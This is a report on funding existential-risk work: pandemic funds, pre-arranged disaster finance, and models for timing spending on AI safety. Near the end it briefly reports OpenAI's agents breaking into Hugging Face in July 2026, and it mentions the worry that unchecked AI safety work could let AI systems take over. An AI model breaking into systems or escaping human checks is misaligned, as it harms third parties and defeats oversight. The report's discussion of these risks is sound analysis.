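CEPI began in 2017. IHME's *Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)* lists its founders as the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust, the World Economic Forum and the governments of Norway and India. Wellcome's *CEPI can develop new vaccines to fight epidemics* gives CEPI's early targets as Lassa fever, Nipah, Rift Valley fever, chikungunya, Disease X and MERS, a severe coronavirus illness. Drug companies have little reason to develop vaccines for diseases that may never spread far, so much of this work would probably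 not happen without a funder like CEPI.

By the start of 2020, CEPI had invested in 18 possible vaccines against five priority pathogens and in three "rapid response platforms", techniques that developers can reuse for a new pathogen (CEPI, 2021). WHO learned of the outbreak in China on 31 December 2019. By 23 January, CEPI had announced three projects to develop vaccines against the new virus, drawing on its MERS work and its platforms. It went on to be the first funder of nine vaccine developers.

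CEPI (2025), responding to a review of its work, reports that seven Covid-19 vaccines it supported were licensed. It also helped lead COVAX, which delivered two billion doses to 146 countries. These figures don't show how much later the vaccines would have come without CEPI, because governments and companies were soon spending far more than it could. Its work in the first 23 days is better evidence, since few other funders were ready that early.

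CEPI was also lucky that the new virus was a coronavirus, because CEPI had already been funding work on another one. If the virus had come from a family nobody had studied, CEPI would have had only its vaccine platforms to build on. CEPI and WHO now favour research on whole families of pathogens, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that earlier work will apply to the next new pathogen.

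Committing money early didn't quickly produce vaccines for most of the listed diseases either. By 2025, eight years after CEPI began, chikungunya had a licensed vaccine. The leading Lassa and MERS vaccines were in the second of the three usual phases of human trials, and those for Nipah and Rift Valley fever hadn't quite reached that phase. Researchers may also need an outbreak to prove that a vaccine works, so the virologist Marie-Paule Kieny, quoted by Health Policy Watch, wants trials to be part of the outbreak response.

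Even for Covid-19, no Western country authorised a vaccine until Britain did in December 2020, more than ten months after CEPI's first Covid-19 vaccine projects began. CEPI now hopes to cut that wait to 100 days. Advance funding shortened the emergency but did not prevent it. That is valuable in a pandemic but would not be enough in a disaster that killed everyone.

### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

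After donors were slow to raise money for the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) in 2016 for the world's poorest countries. The facility had two independent parts, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). One was cash that a committee could release, with Australia, Germany and Japan as the voting members. The other was insurance worth up to $425 million.

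Investors provided $320 million of the cover by buying bonds, and insurance companies promised the other $105 million. If no qualifying outbreak occurred before July 2020, the investors would get their money back, with interest. If one did, they would lose some or all of it to the affected countries. Donors paid the premiums. For a coronavirus, the insurance paid out only if an outbreak met all these conditions:

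- At least 12 weeks had passed since it began.
- There were at least 250 cases, and more than 20% of the total were confirmed.
- At least 250 people had died in countries that belonged to the World Bank's two main lending arms.
- At least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
- Cases in the member countries were growing exponentially, as judged by an independent firm.

The 12-week rule, counted from WHO's first alert, alone ruled out any payment before late March 2020. Covid-19 met the growth condition on 31 March, but the firm needed another week's data to confirm it and reported in mid-April. The committee allocated the money on 27 April, 118 days after the alert. All of it had reached the recipients by 30 September.

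The insurance paid $195.84 million, the most it could pay for a coronavirus. This was all of the $150 million in one class of cover plus a sixth of the $275 million in the other, which was mainly for influenza. Divided among 64 countries, the payment averaged about $3 million each.

In the bank's defence, the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world total, when the outbreak met the conditions. So the money wasn't very late by the official count, though many of these countries could do little testing. But by the end of April they were competing with the rest of the world for masks and other equipment, and the money would have bought more in February.

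The rules had already failed to release money for an Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in August 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people. The insurance covered Ebola and was supposed to pay $45 million once 250 people had died. But the bonds also required a set number of cases or deaths in more than one country, according to a World Bank official quoted by Strohecker for Reuters. Nearly all the deaths were in the DRC, so the insurance paid nothing.

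The facility's cash funding worked better. The committee released $50 million for this outbreak in 2019, after giving $11.4 million for a smaller one the year before. The World Bank's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) Released an Additional $10 Million* (2019) records that one instalment arrived within three days of the committee's approval. But the committee wasn't especially quick to decide, since all of the $50 million came at least five months after the outbreak began.

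The insurance was so rigid partly because investors were providing the money. Investors won't buy a bond if a committee of donors can decide at any moment that they lose their money, so they need conditions that an outsider can verify. Such conditions tend to depend on confirmed cases and deaths, which come late. A fund that holds its own money has no investors to satisfy, so it can act on weaker evidence.

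Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and got back more than that because a once-in-a-century pandemic struck in the last months of the three-year policy. In most three-year periods they would have received nothing. If the premiums had gone into the cash pot instead, they would have provided less than the Covid-19 payment, but the money would have been available for Ebola in 2018 and for the coronavirus in January 2020.

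Neither part of the PEF could pay for preparation. A country next to an outbreak was not eligible until the disease crossed the border. The World Bank let the insurance lapse in July 2020 and closed the facility on 30 April 2021.

### The Pandemic Fund

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, pays mainly for the preparation that the PEF excluded. Poorer countries use its grants for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers. Its projects aren't tied to a list of pathogens, so a laboratory built for Ebola can also test for a new pathogen. The fund can also release money faster during an outbreak, as it did with $129 million for countries affected by mpox, according to Pandemic Fund (2026).

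World leaders asked for the Pandemic Fund after Covid-19, and it opened in 2022 with $1.4 billion in pledges. Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges* reports an estimated shortfall of $10.5 billion a year in spending on pandemic preparedness and response. By June 2026, 28 contributors had pledged nearly $3 billion, according to the Pandemic Fund's *For a Resilient World* (2026), but that total would cover the estimated shortfall for less than four months.

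The fund had awarded $1.4 billion of this to 67 projects in three rounds. It says these grants unlocked another $10.1 billion, with $4 billion from the countries' own budgets and the rest from international partners. Some of those governments and development banks might have spent the money on health anyway, so the grants probably unlocked less than the fund says.

Countries asked the Pandemic Fund for more than six times what it had to give. The programme notes for *Priya Basu, the Pandemic Fund* (2026), a CSIS podcast with the fund's head, describe its finances as "fragile and voluntary". According to the notes, the Trump administration still supports the fund, and the fund's managers hope to triple its size.

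A competition for grants can also miss the places that most need them. In the Pandemic Fund's *Announcement* (2025), the board named 15 high-risk countries that the fund had never supported, including Guinea and Liberia, two of the countries at the centre of the 2014 Ebola epidemic. The board agreed to open a round for these 15 in March 2026, with an amount set aside for each country and a year to apply.

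It is hard to tell whether such preparation works until an outbreak comes. When Ebola broke out again in the DRC in 2026, the main testing centre was a laboratory that an earlier project, separate from the Pandemic Fund, had helped set up (World Bank, 2026). Staff could start testing without first having to find money for a building. The same project had refurbished the national emergency centre four years before the outbreak, and a warehouse in that building held emergency supplies. This is the bank's account of its own work, and it doesn't show how many infections the laboratory prevented.

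### Cash before a flood in Bangladesh

The best evidence on paying before a disaster comes from the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. In July 2020 the World Food Programme (WFP), a UN agency, sent money to 23,434 very poor households because forecasters expected severe flooding. Each household received 4,500 taka ($53, according to Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers*), roughly enough for two weeks of food. The transfers totaled only about $1.2 million.

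The UN had agreed in advance on the recipients, the rules and the source of the money, its Central Emergency Response Fund. The first trigger was met on 4 July, when forecasts showed a better than even chance of a flow that the river reaches about once in five years. This allowed staff to start telephoning households on existing lists of vulnerable people. The second was met on 11 July, when the forecast water level rose more than 0.85 metres above the official danger level, and it released the cash. More than half of the households received it on 14 July. On average, the money arrived seven days before the flood peaked locally, whereas similar payments for the 2019 flood came about 100 days after the peak.

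Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early*, measured the effects of the payments. They couldn't randomise the payments in an emergency, but WFP had accidentally created a comparison group. It had time to hire only one of the country's 16 mobile-money companies, so households without a working account at that company got nothing. Ten to 12 weeks after the payments, the researchers telephoned 6,803 households that WFP had chosen to pay and 2,235 that it had left out. About five months after the flood, they surveyed a smaller sample about hunger during the flood.

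| Outcome | Left out | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Moved livestock to safety before the flood | 17% | 21% |
| Bought food before the flood | 38% | 42% |
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |
| Children ate three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Households that received cash also lost somewhat less of their livestock, crops and belongings. After five months, the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, but adults in the paid households were eating better.

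The two groups were similar in most ways, although the people WFP paid had slightly more schooling. Among people with no schooling, the gains in welfare were about the same, but the effects on preparation and losses were no longer statistically significant. The researchers had no survey from before the flood, so they can't rule out other differences. The large effect on hunger also relies on people's memories of events five months earlier.

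A bigger limitation for anyone designing a fund is that the study compares early cash with no cash, so it can't show that $53 before a flood is better than $53 the day after. Pople and colleagues tested whether each extra day of warning helped, but the apparent benefits were no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The case for paying early is therefore indirect. Goats have to be moved to high ground before they drown, and families who received cash were more likely to move them in time.

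### How little of disaster aid comes early

Such schemes are still a small part of aid. According to UNDRR's *Financing prevention and de-risking investment*, as little as $2 of every $100 of development aid between 2019 and 2023 went primarily to reducing the risk of disasters. That is above the 1% the 2009 UN forum recommended. But less than 3% of humanitarian aid went to prevention and preparedness, far below the 10% the forum recommended.

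Pre-arranged finance is money whose amount, recipient and release conditions are set before a disaster. Its share of international crisis funding rose from 0.5% in 2017 to 1.1% in 2022, according to figures quoted by the Center for Global Development. *Pre-arranged disaster finance hits record high, Centre for Disaster Protection finds* (Mixides, 2025) reports a later figure of about 1.2%, or $889 million.

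*The State of Pre-Arranged Financing for Disasters* (Centre for Disaster Protection, 2025) puts pre-arranged finance at a record $9.4 billion in 2024. This is the total that countries could have drawn on if disaster had struck, while actual payouts that year were $879 million. Less than 7% of the cover was for low-income countries, and much of the recent growth came from loans that countries must repay.

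These loans can be flexible. Nepal used a $50 million credit line for a flood in 2020 and again for an earthquake in 2024, according to Nagaria's *From coverage to payouts*. Britain committed £66.6 million of its aid to pre-arranged finance in 2024–25, according to FCDO's *UK pre-arranged finance (PAF) for disasters* (2026). A panel convened by the Centre for Disaster Protection wants the worldwide total of such finance to grow tenfold by 2035 (*Crisis Protection 2.0*), but the aid cuts of 2025 make that harder.

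Most pre-arranged finance still pays for the response to a disaster. A country can be well insured against floods and do nothing to make them less likely or less harmful. For existential risk, the relevant figure is the share spent on prevention.

### What would suit a risk with no second chance

The arrangements differed most in what released the money:

| Arrangement | What released the money | Timing |
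|---|---|---|
| CEPI's first Covid-19 projects | CEPI's own decision | Announced within 23 days of the first alert |
| PEF cash for Ebola in the DRC | A committee's vote | At least five months into the outbreak |
| PEF insurance for Covid-19 | A fixed rule based mainly on cases and deaths | Allocated 118 days after the first alert |
| Cash in Bangladesh | A fixed rule based on a forecast | A week before the local peak, on average |

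Neither fixed rules nor judgement has been consistently better. In Bangladesh, a fixed rule got money to most of the families before the flood peaked, but under the PEF's fixed rule it took 118 days to allocate anything for Covid-19. Using judgement, CEPI announced its first projects within 23 days, while the PEF's committee took at least five months to release cash for Ebola. The rule in Bangladesh worked because it used a sign that came before the harm, and a fund for extinction risks would have to do the same. For AI, the sign might be a test showing that a system can do most AI research by itself.

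Forecasters in Bangladesh had decades of river measurements and could see how often they had been right, but nobody has a record like that for AI catastrophes. The fund would have to accept many false alarms, and how many depends on what they cost. If acting early costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the danger were real, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger is above 1%. The PEF's rules demanded something much closer to certainty. In Bangladesh a false alarm would have cost little, since the money would still have gone to families who needed food.

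A trigger also helps only if it leaves people enough time to do something useful. A week is enough to buy rice or move cattle, but training a safety researcher takes years, and a danger might give no warning. A trigger could therefore release extra money for things people can buy quickly, such as computing power for safety tests, but slow work such as training researchers has to start without waiting for a trigger.

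Existential-risk work needs standing capital, meaning cash the fund already holds. The Pandemic Fund can return to its donors after each outbreak, when they are most willing to give, but a fund against extinction can't count on a frightening but survivable disaster to prompt new pledges. Standing capital isn't sufficient, however. The PEF's bondholders had already paid in their $320 million when Ebola struck the DRC, but the rules prevented the money from being used.

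Naming recipients beforehand saves time too. WFP reached 38,000 of its 40,000 target households by phone within days because it already had lists, but it paid fewer than 24,000, largely because it depended on one payment company. An AI fund could sign agreements with research groups before it needed them, and should have more than one group for each task in case the first can't deliver. It would also need to review its choices regularly, since the best group today may be working on the wrong kind of system in three years.

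CEPI's spending on platforms and its allowance for Disease X would also suit an AI risk fund, because the exact form of an AI disaster is as hard to predict as the next virus. The fund could support methods that might work on several kinds of AI system and reserve part of its budget for dangers no one has identified yet.

Learning from failure is the feature of these funds that carries over least to extinction risks. The World Bank set the triggers for its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) with WHO's help, using data on past outbreaks, but within about two years they failed to release the insurance money for Ebola. The Bank's members could then close the PEF and support something different. Nobody could fix a fund after an extinction, so the people running it would have to find such mistakes in advance by testing the rules against past near misses and invented emergencies. They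 could also let a committee release money before the trigger is met, but not block it afterwards. Under that rule, the PEF's insurance could have paid for Ebola in the DRC, though investors would have charged more for the cover or refused to provide it.

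## Whether to spend now or save until advanced AI is closer

A fund that already has its money must choose how much to spend each year. If it spends too quickly, it may pay for work on the wrong kind of AI and have little left when the danger is easier to see. If it saves for too long, advanced AI may arrive before the money has had any effect.

### Ord's essay on early and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that another risk mattered more, that she had studied the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord calls this nearsightedness, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Other things being equal, it is therefore better to work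 on it later.

Other things aren't equal, because some work is worth more the earlier it happens. If a movement is training specialists for the wrong risk, someone who notices this early saves years of wasted effort. Education and political influence are also more useful to people who get them sooner. Recruitment can compound, since new members recruit others, and Ord thought an early hour of it could well produce a hundred hours of later work. (He warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.)

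Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding more people at the end won't speed it up much. Ord was least certain about this effect, because business examples suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

He guessed that research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. If so, choosing between them would change the value of the work by a factor of a hundred. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or attract mainstream academics to the subject.

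In 2014, Ord advised concentrating on growth and direction for about a decade and on specific risks after that. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. That decade is now over, so by his reasoning a larger share of the money should go to direct research than in 2014.

### A small example

A simple formula, with invented numbers, shows what the choice depends on. Compared with a dollar spent now, a saved dollar is worth:

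(1 − p) × (1 + r) × k

Here p is the chance that advanced AI arrives before the fund spends the dollar, r is the total investment return until the fund spends it, and k is how much a dollar achieves later relative to a dollar today. Suppose the fund saves for five years, p is 0.2, and r is 0.3, or a little over 5% a year. Then (1 − p)(1 + r) = 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, so saving is better only if k is more than about 0.96.

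With those values, the risk of being too late and the investment return almost cancel out, so the result depends mainly on k. Ord's guesses correspond to a k of at least 10 for specific research and 0.1 for growth. A dollar saved for the research would be worth more than $10 spent now, while a dollar withheld from recruitment would lose about 90% of its value. Those guesses covered a wait of decades, so they would be too extreme for a five-year wait, but they show why a fund might spend on one kind of work and save for another in the same year.

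### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

The formula treats saving as a single decision, but a real fund decides again every year. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) looks for the best spending schedule over many years for a hypothetical funder who controls all the money that effective altruists had set aside for AI risk.

The funder has three stocks. Money is M. Research, R, includes technical knowledge and trained researchers. Influence, I, is the degree of control over how others develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or laws. Each year the funder spends x on research and y on influence, and saves the rest. With Cook's best guesses filled in, the stocks change at these yearly rates:

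- Money: r × M − x − y
- Research: x^0.3 − 0.03 × R
- Influence: c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

The small exponents on x and y mean returns diminish steeply. Doubling the research budget produces only 23% more new research a year, and doubling the influence budget produces only 15% more new influence. Research goes out of date at 3% a year, but influence halves in less than three years, because a company the funder has built ties with may fall behind its rivals. The factor c shrinks as more groups compete to influence AI developers.

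Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S. If AGI arrives, the chance that it goes well is:

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve, where S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success and l sets the steepness. For each year, the model multiplies Q by the probability that AGI arrives in that year and discounts the result by 2% a year for other disasters that might make the work useless. The best schedule gives the highest total over all years.

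Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3% of its capital a year. Their best schedules for 2022–2030 were all higher:

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% a year | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

"Easy" means a 25% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, "medium" means 10% and "hard" means 4%. When safety is hard, the best spending rate is the highest in the table for short timelines and the lowest for long ones. This is because the curve is S-shaped, so a funder starting on the flat bottom gains little until preparedness reaches the steep part. With decades available, the funder can save and reach that part later, but with only eight years it has to spend quickly.

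The benefit of getting the schedule right varied just as much. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule raised the discounted chance of success by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median.

### How far to trust the model

The model's inputs date from October 2022. Cook and Corlouer started with $4 billion, based on effective altruists' wealth of about $32 billion. More than half of that wealth was Sam Bankman-Fried's, and FTX collapsed 18 days after they published. In their model, halving the starting money lowers the discounted chance of success from 0.32 to 0.22. They also assumed that the money's annual growth would slow from 20% to 8.5%. Cook said he had thought about each of the around 40 inputs for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

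The funder should spend faster if returns diminish less steeply, if other disasters are more likely, or if it starts with more money. Slower investment growth lowers the best spending rate, but that rate stayed above what the community was spending even when Cook and Corlouer cut assumed growth to 5%.

The recommended spending rate is much less certain. When Cook allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs at once, the best fixed rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until then and 6% afterwards. These results still support spending more than the community did, but at rates far below 35%.

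*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) finds that a funder loses more by expecting advanced AI too late than by expecting it too early. If a funder who is almost certain of medium timelines learns that timelines are short and changes its schedule, its chance of success rises by 40%. For a funder who is almost certain of short timelines, the opposite correction raises it by 20%. On Cook's inputs, a funder who can't tell which is right should therefore lean towards spending early.

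The model is less helpful on how much to keep for a last-minute warning. If the funder learned that AGI was a year away and could spend 20% of its money in that time, its score would rise by 56%. Cook and Corlouer were surprised to find that the prospect of such a warning also increased the best rate of spending beforehand. That is hard to reconcile with Cook's expectation, in the later simulations, that removing the warning would increase that rate.

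Cook and Corlouer thought the biggest omission from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* was research that other people would do anyway. If there is a lot of it, when the funder spends hardly matters. They also assumed that spending can't delay AGI, so their model leaves out the value of a successful campaign to slow it down. One reader thought the paper's 2% yearly chance of some other disaster was far too high, and a lower figure would favour more saving.

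### Patient giving

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, has argued for waiting much longer. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* (2020) gives the example of $1,000 invested at 5% a year, which grows to more than $125,000 in 100 years and about $17 million in 200.

Investment growth alone doesn't settle whether to spend now or save, because the world will also be richer later. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) finds that in a variety of circumstances, patient funders should invest everything they have for a long time and let impatient funders pay first. This argument depends partly on other donors being impatient. A patient donor who pays for something today may only replace money that an impatient donor would have spent.

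For a donor acting alone, *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives a formula for the share of a fund to spend each year:

(r × η − r + δ) ÷ η

Here r is the yearly investment return, δ is the donor's discount rate, and η measures the falling value of each extra dollar, as in Martin and Pindyck's rule. If η is 1, r drops out and the donor should spend a share equal to δ each year. A patient donor with a δ of 1% would spend 1% a year. If there is also a 10% chance each year that advanced AI arrives and makes the money useless, δ rises to about 11%, and the donor should spend about 11% a year.

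The same danger lowers the expected value of investing the $1,000. At 5% interest, it is about $48,000 after a century if the chance of losing everything is 1% each year, but only about $3.50 if the chance is 10%. Assuming that a dollar does as much good later as today, saving beats spending now only if the yearly chance of AI or some other event ending the opportunity is below about 4.8%.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that people who receive money can invest it themselves. If a poor family is given cash and buys a roof instead of shares, it has judged that the roof is worth more to it. This is a good objection to making poor people wait for help, but it is weaker for existential risk, because the people who would benefit most don't exist yet and can't make that choice.

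### Saving money to buy AI labour

A newer argument for saving involves waiting years rather than centuries. William MacAskill and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argue in its podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) that large donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, not before it. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do AI research and so improve very quickly.

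Advocates of saving think investments chosen with advanced AI in mind could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times. They also expect each dollar to buy more later. Charities now grow slowly because good staff are hard to find, but a donor who could hire millions of AI systems as researchers wouldn't have that problem. The donor could assign them to pandemic defences, computer security or interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside AI systems. On this view, money becomes most useful just as AGI arrives, so donors don't need to spend it all before then.

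Estimates of the return on saved money differ widely. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) assumes about 5% a year after inflation. A commenter thought 50–100% a year was reasonable for funds that bet on AI, given their record and the chance that AI-related industries might grow from about 3% of the world's capital to nearly all of it. That growth would multiply an investment about 30 times over a decade, or about 40% a year, which is below the commenter's range. Dickens replied that shares that have done unusually well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards, and that anyone who expects another boom must explain why prices don't already reflect it.

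*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), a reply from Manifund, which runs a regranting programme, accepts that the returns could be very high but recommends spending much sooner. MacAskill had suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of its current budget by the end of 2029, while Manifund puts the figure at 30–50%.

The reply's main argument against waiting is that other donors' money will grow too, since many of them already hold shares in AI companies. Suppose someone could give $1 billion this year, which would be half of all philanthropic funding. If they wait until it has grown tenfold, they will have $10 billion. But by then the reply expects new donors to have arrived, whose $100 billion a year will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion a year. The person's share would fall from 50% to about 1%. Even if the new donors had only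 a tenth as much, it would fall below 10%.

This assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of the total, which is close to the logarithmic returns that 80,000 Hours considers most likely. MacAskill and Davidson could answer that AI labour would change those returns, because the millionth AI researcher might find useful work more easily than the millionth human recruit. But they list crowding out among the objections to their own case. Another objection is that some learning has to happen step by step in the real world, however much thinking a donor can buy. For instance, a charity that wants to distribute protective equipment still has to build a factory and see what goes wrong.

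Funders who save to buy AI labour later may also be unable to trust its work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more on AI systems for safety as those systems improve. Checking everything the systems produce would slow progress, but leaving their work unchecked could give them the power to take over. Someone therefore has to fund research on how to tell when AI output is reliable before anyone can safely buy AI labour in bulk. According to a summary by her interviewer, Wiblin, Cotra would also use the time beforehand for work that inherently takes a long time.

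MacAskill thinks donors should keep giving now, and that the best use of money is often to pay for things that will let them give more, and more effectively, at the critical time. The Manifund reply says that this is hard to distinguish from ordinary grants, which also create organisations and teach donors what works. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that people can't always wait for later AI systems to solve the problems that advanced AI creates. So the disagreement is mostly about how many good early projects exist. MacAskill thinks they could absorb hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while Manifund thinks they could absorb far more, partly through spending on American elections.

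Someone whose main worry is extinction has more reason to agree with Manifund. A commenter on the reply points out that MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ greatly in value, so he may value influence during the intelligence explosion more than reducing the risk of catastrophe before it. MacAskill and Davidson also say the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

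### What the 2026 forecasts imply

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive range from within a few years to several decades. Ord collects many of them in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Each forecaster uses a different definition, so the dates aren't strictly comparable:

- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030.
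- Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. He gives a 10% chance of its taking more than about 25 years.
- Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the pace of technological progress. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years.
- Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the automation of all remote work.

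Ord hadn't changed his mind much by July, when he said in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that transformative AI is probably a decade away.

These forecasts can supply p in the formula for a fund that would save for about five years. Kokotajlo's median implies a p of at least 0.5, and Ord puts his own at about 0.2. The 0.1 for someone with a median like Erdil's is an assumption. The last two columns show how effective a dollar spent later would have to be, relative to one spent today, for saving to be the better choice.

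| Forecast | p | k needed if money grows by 30% | k needed if money grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 0.5 | 1.54 | 0.20 |
| Ord | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Median like Erdil's | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

If the fund earns ordinary returns, then under Kokotajlo's forecast it should save only for work that would be at least 50% more effective in five years. Under a forecast like Erdil's, it can save even for work that will be slightly less effective by then. With a tenfold return, it should save under any of these forecasts unless later money will be far less effective, as Manifund expects.

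However, the last column may overstate the case for saving. AI shares would probably rise most in futures where advanced AI comes soon. If its arrival makes money useless, those gains come too late to spend, and r should be the lower return in futures where AI progress is slow. A fund can count on the tenfold return only if it can sell its shares and spend the money before or during the intelligence explosion.

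Dickens suggests setting the spending rate from the whole forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, not just the median. He divides the money among possible arrival dates according to their probability, and spends each part evenly up to its date. If AI is equally likely to arrive in 5 or 10 years, he spends half the money over 5 years and half over 10, which comes to 15% of the starting sum a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. For a forecast with a median of seven years, his model gives a first-year spending rate of about 20%.

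Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Applied to the three years from early 2026, Dickens's method works out roughly as follows:

- The fund spends all of the 28% set aside for this term.
- The next term's arrival would be about five years away on average, so the fund spends three-fifths of the 35%, or 21% of its money.
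- The term after that is about nine years away, so it spends a third of the 13%, or 4%.
- If the remaining arrivals are 25 years away on average, it spends 3%.

That comes to 56% of the fund by early 2029. A similar calculation with Ord's forecast gives about 30%. Both are far above MacAskill's 5%, but the method ignores investment returns, which are his main reason for waiting.

Ord's wide range also makes a stronger case for patient giving than a fixed yearly risk does. It implies a 10% chance that transformative AI takes more than a century. On that basis, $1,000 saved for 100 years at 5% has an expected value of about $13,000, or less than $2,000 if there is also a 2% chance each year of some other disaster. A small patient fund could therefore make sense even for someone who expects AI much sooner, provided the fund lasts that long and its later managers still share the founder's aims.

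Some people would plan mainly for an early arrival of advanced AI, because the world would be least prepared then. Ord agrees that governments should do more to hedge against an early arrival but thinks people who already work on AI risk may hedge too much. MacAskill and Taylor (2026), in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, also dispute that effort aimed at an early arrival must do the most good.

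Ord gives the example of a book that takes five years to have an effect. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have, so it is still worth writing if it was much better than the author's other options. A programme that spends five years training safety researchers would keep the same share on Ord's forecast, but at most half on Kokotajlo's. For the programme to be a better choice than a grant that takes effect within a year, its potential benefit would have to be a little over 1.25 times the grant's on Ord's forecast and more than twice the grant's on Kokotajlo's.

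## The funds that exist in 2026

Most of the money for existential-risk work in 2026 comes from private donors. Coefficient Giving has long been the biggest of them, and several smaller funds support projects that are too new or too small for a large foundation. The founders and staff of AI companies could soon give far more than all the existing funds combined, but so far nobody has reserved much of that money for existential risk.

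### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Since 2014, it has directed more than $8 billion to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the effective altruism movement, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report on KSL.

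Coefficient Giving chooses fields by asking how important, neglected and tractable each problem is, the same questions 80,000 Hours used to build its formula. Specialists in each field then look for grants. Coefficient Giving spreads its money across fields rather than putting it all into the one that ranks first. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to the health charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion for the year. That increase is hard to reconcile with the 80,000 Hours estimate that work on AI is plausibly 100 times more effective than work on global health. It makes more sense for a funder that doubts such large ratios, or that thinks the AI field couldn't use another $825 million in a year.

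Coefficient Giving called the increase a one-off surge. It expects other donors to give much more to these charities in the next few years, so it is paying now to fill gaps and build programmes those donors can expand. EA Funds, which pools donations for causes popular with effective altruists, thinks AI safety needs a similar surge.

Coefficient Giving also publishes calls for proposals on AI. In February 2025 it listed 21 areas of technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million on them over five months. This is more proactive than waiting for applications, because the funder decides what work it wants, but it still depends on somebody offering to do that work.

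One of its grantees, Redwood Research, shows why it can help to fund a group before anyone urgently needs it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and OpenAI asked Redwood to be one of two outside investigators. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Recruiting a team with the same skills after the break-in would have taken months.

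### The smaller funds

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, when it closed its Long-Term Future Fund. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or an average of about $43,000 each. The new one started with about $1 million, enough for about 23 grants of that size, and is trying to raise several times more.

Most of the Transformative AI Fund's money will go to technical AI safety and AI governance, and to supporting work such as forecasting and training researchers. A small part may go to other questions that advanced AI raises, including the moral status of digital minds. The fund won't support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons unless the project also concerns AI, because its staff see fewer opportunities in those fields and know less about them. EA Funds therefore made its main choice between risks before anyone applied.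 On the fund's page, *Transformative AI Fund*, EA Funds tells donors who doubt that AI will be transformative or dangerous that they should probably give elsewhere.

Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, heads the fund full-time. At launch, the fund was hiring a second full-time grantmaker. Loïc Watine directs EA Funds as a whole, and Caleb Parikh, who led the old fund, is an adviser.

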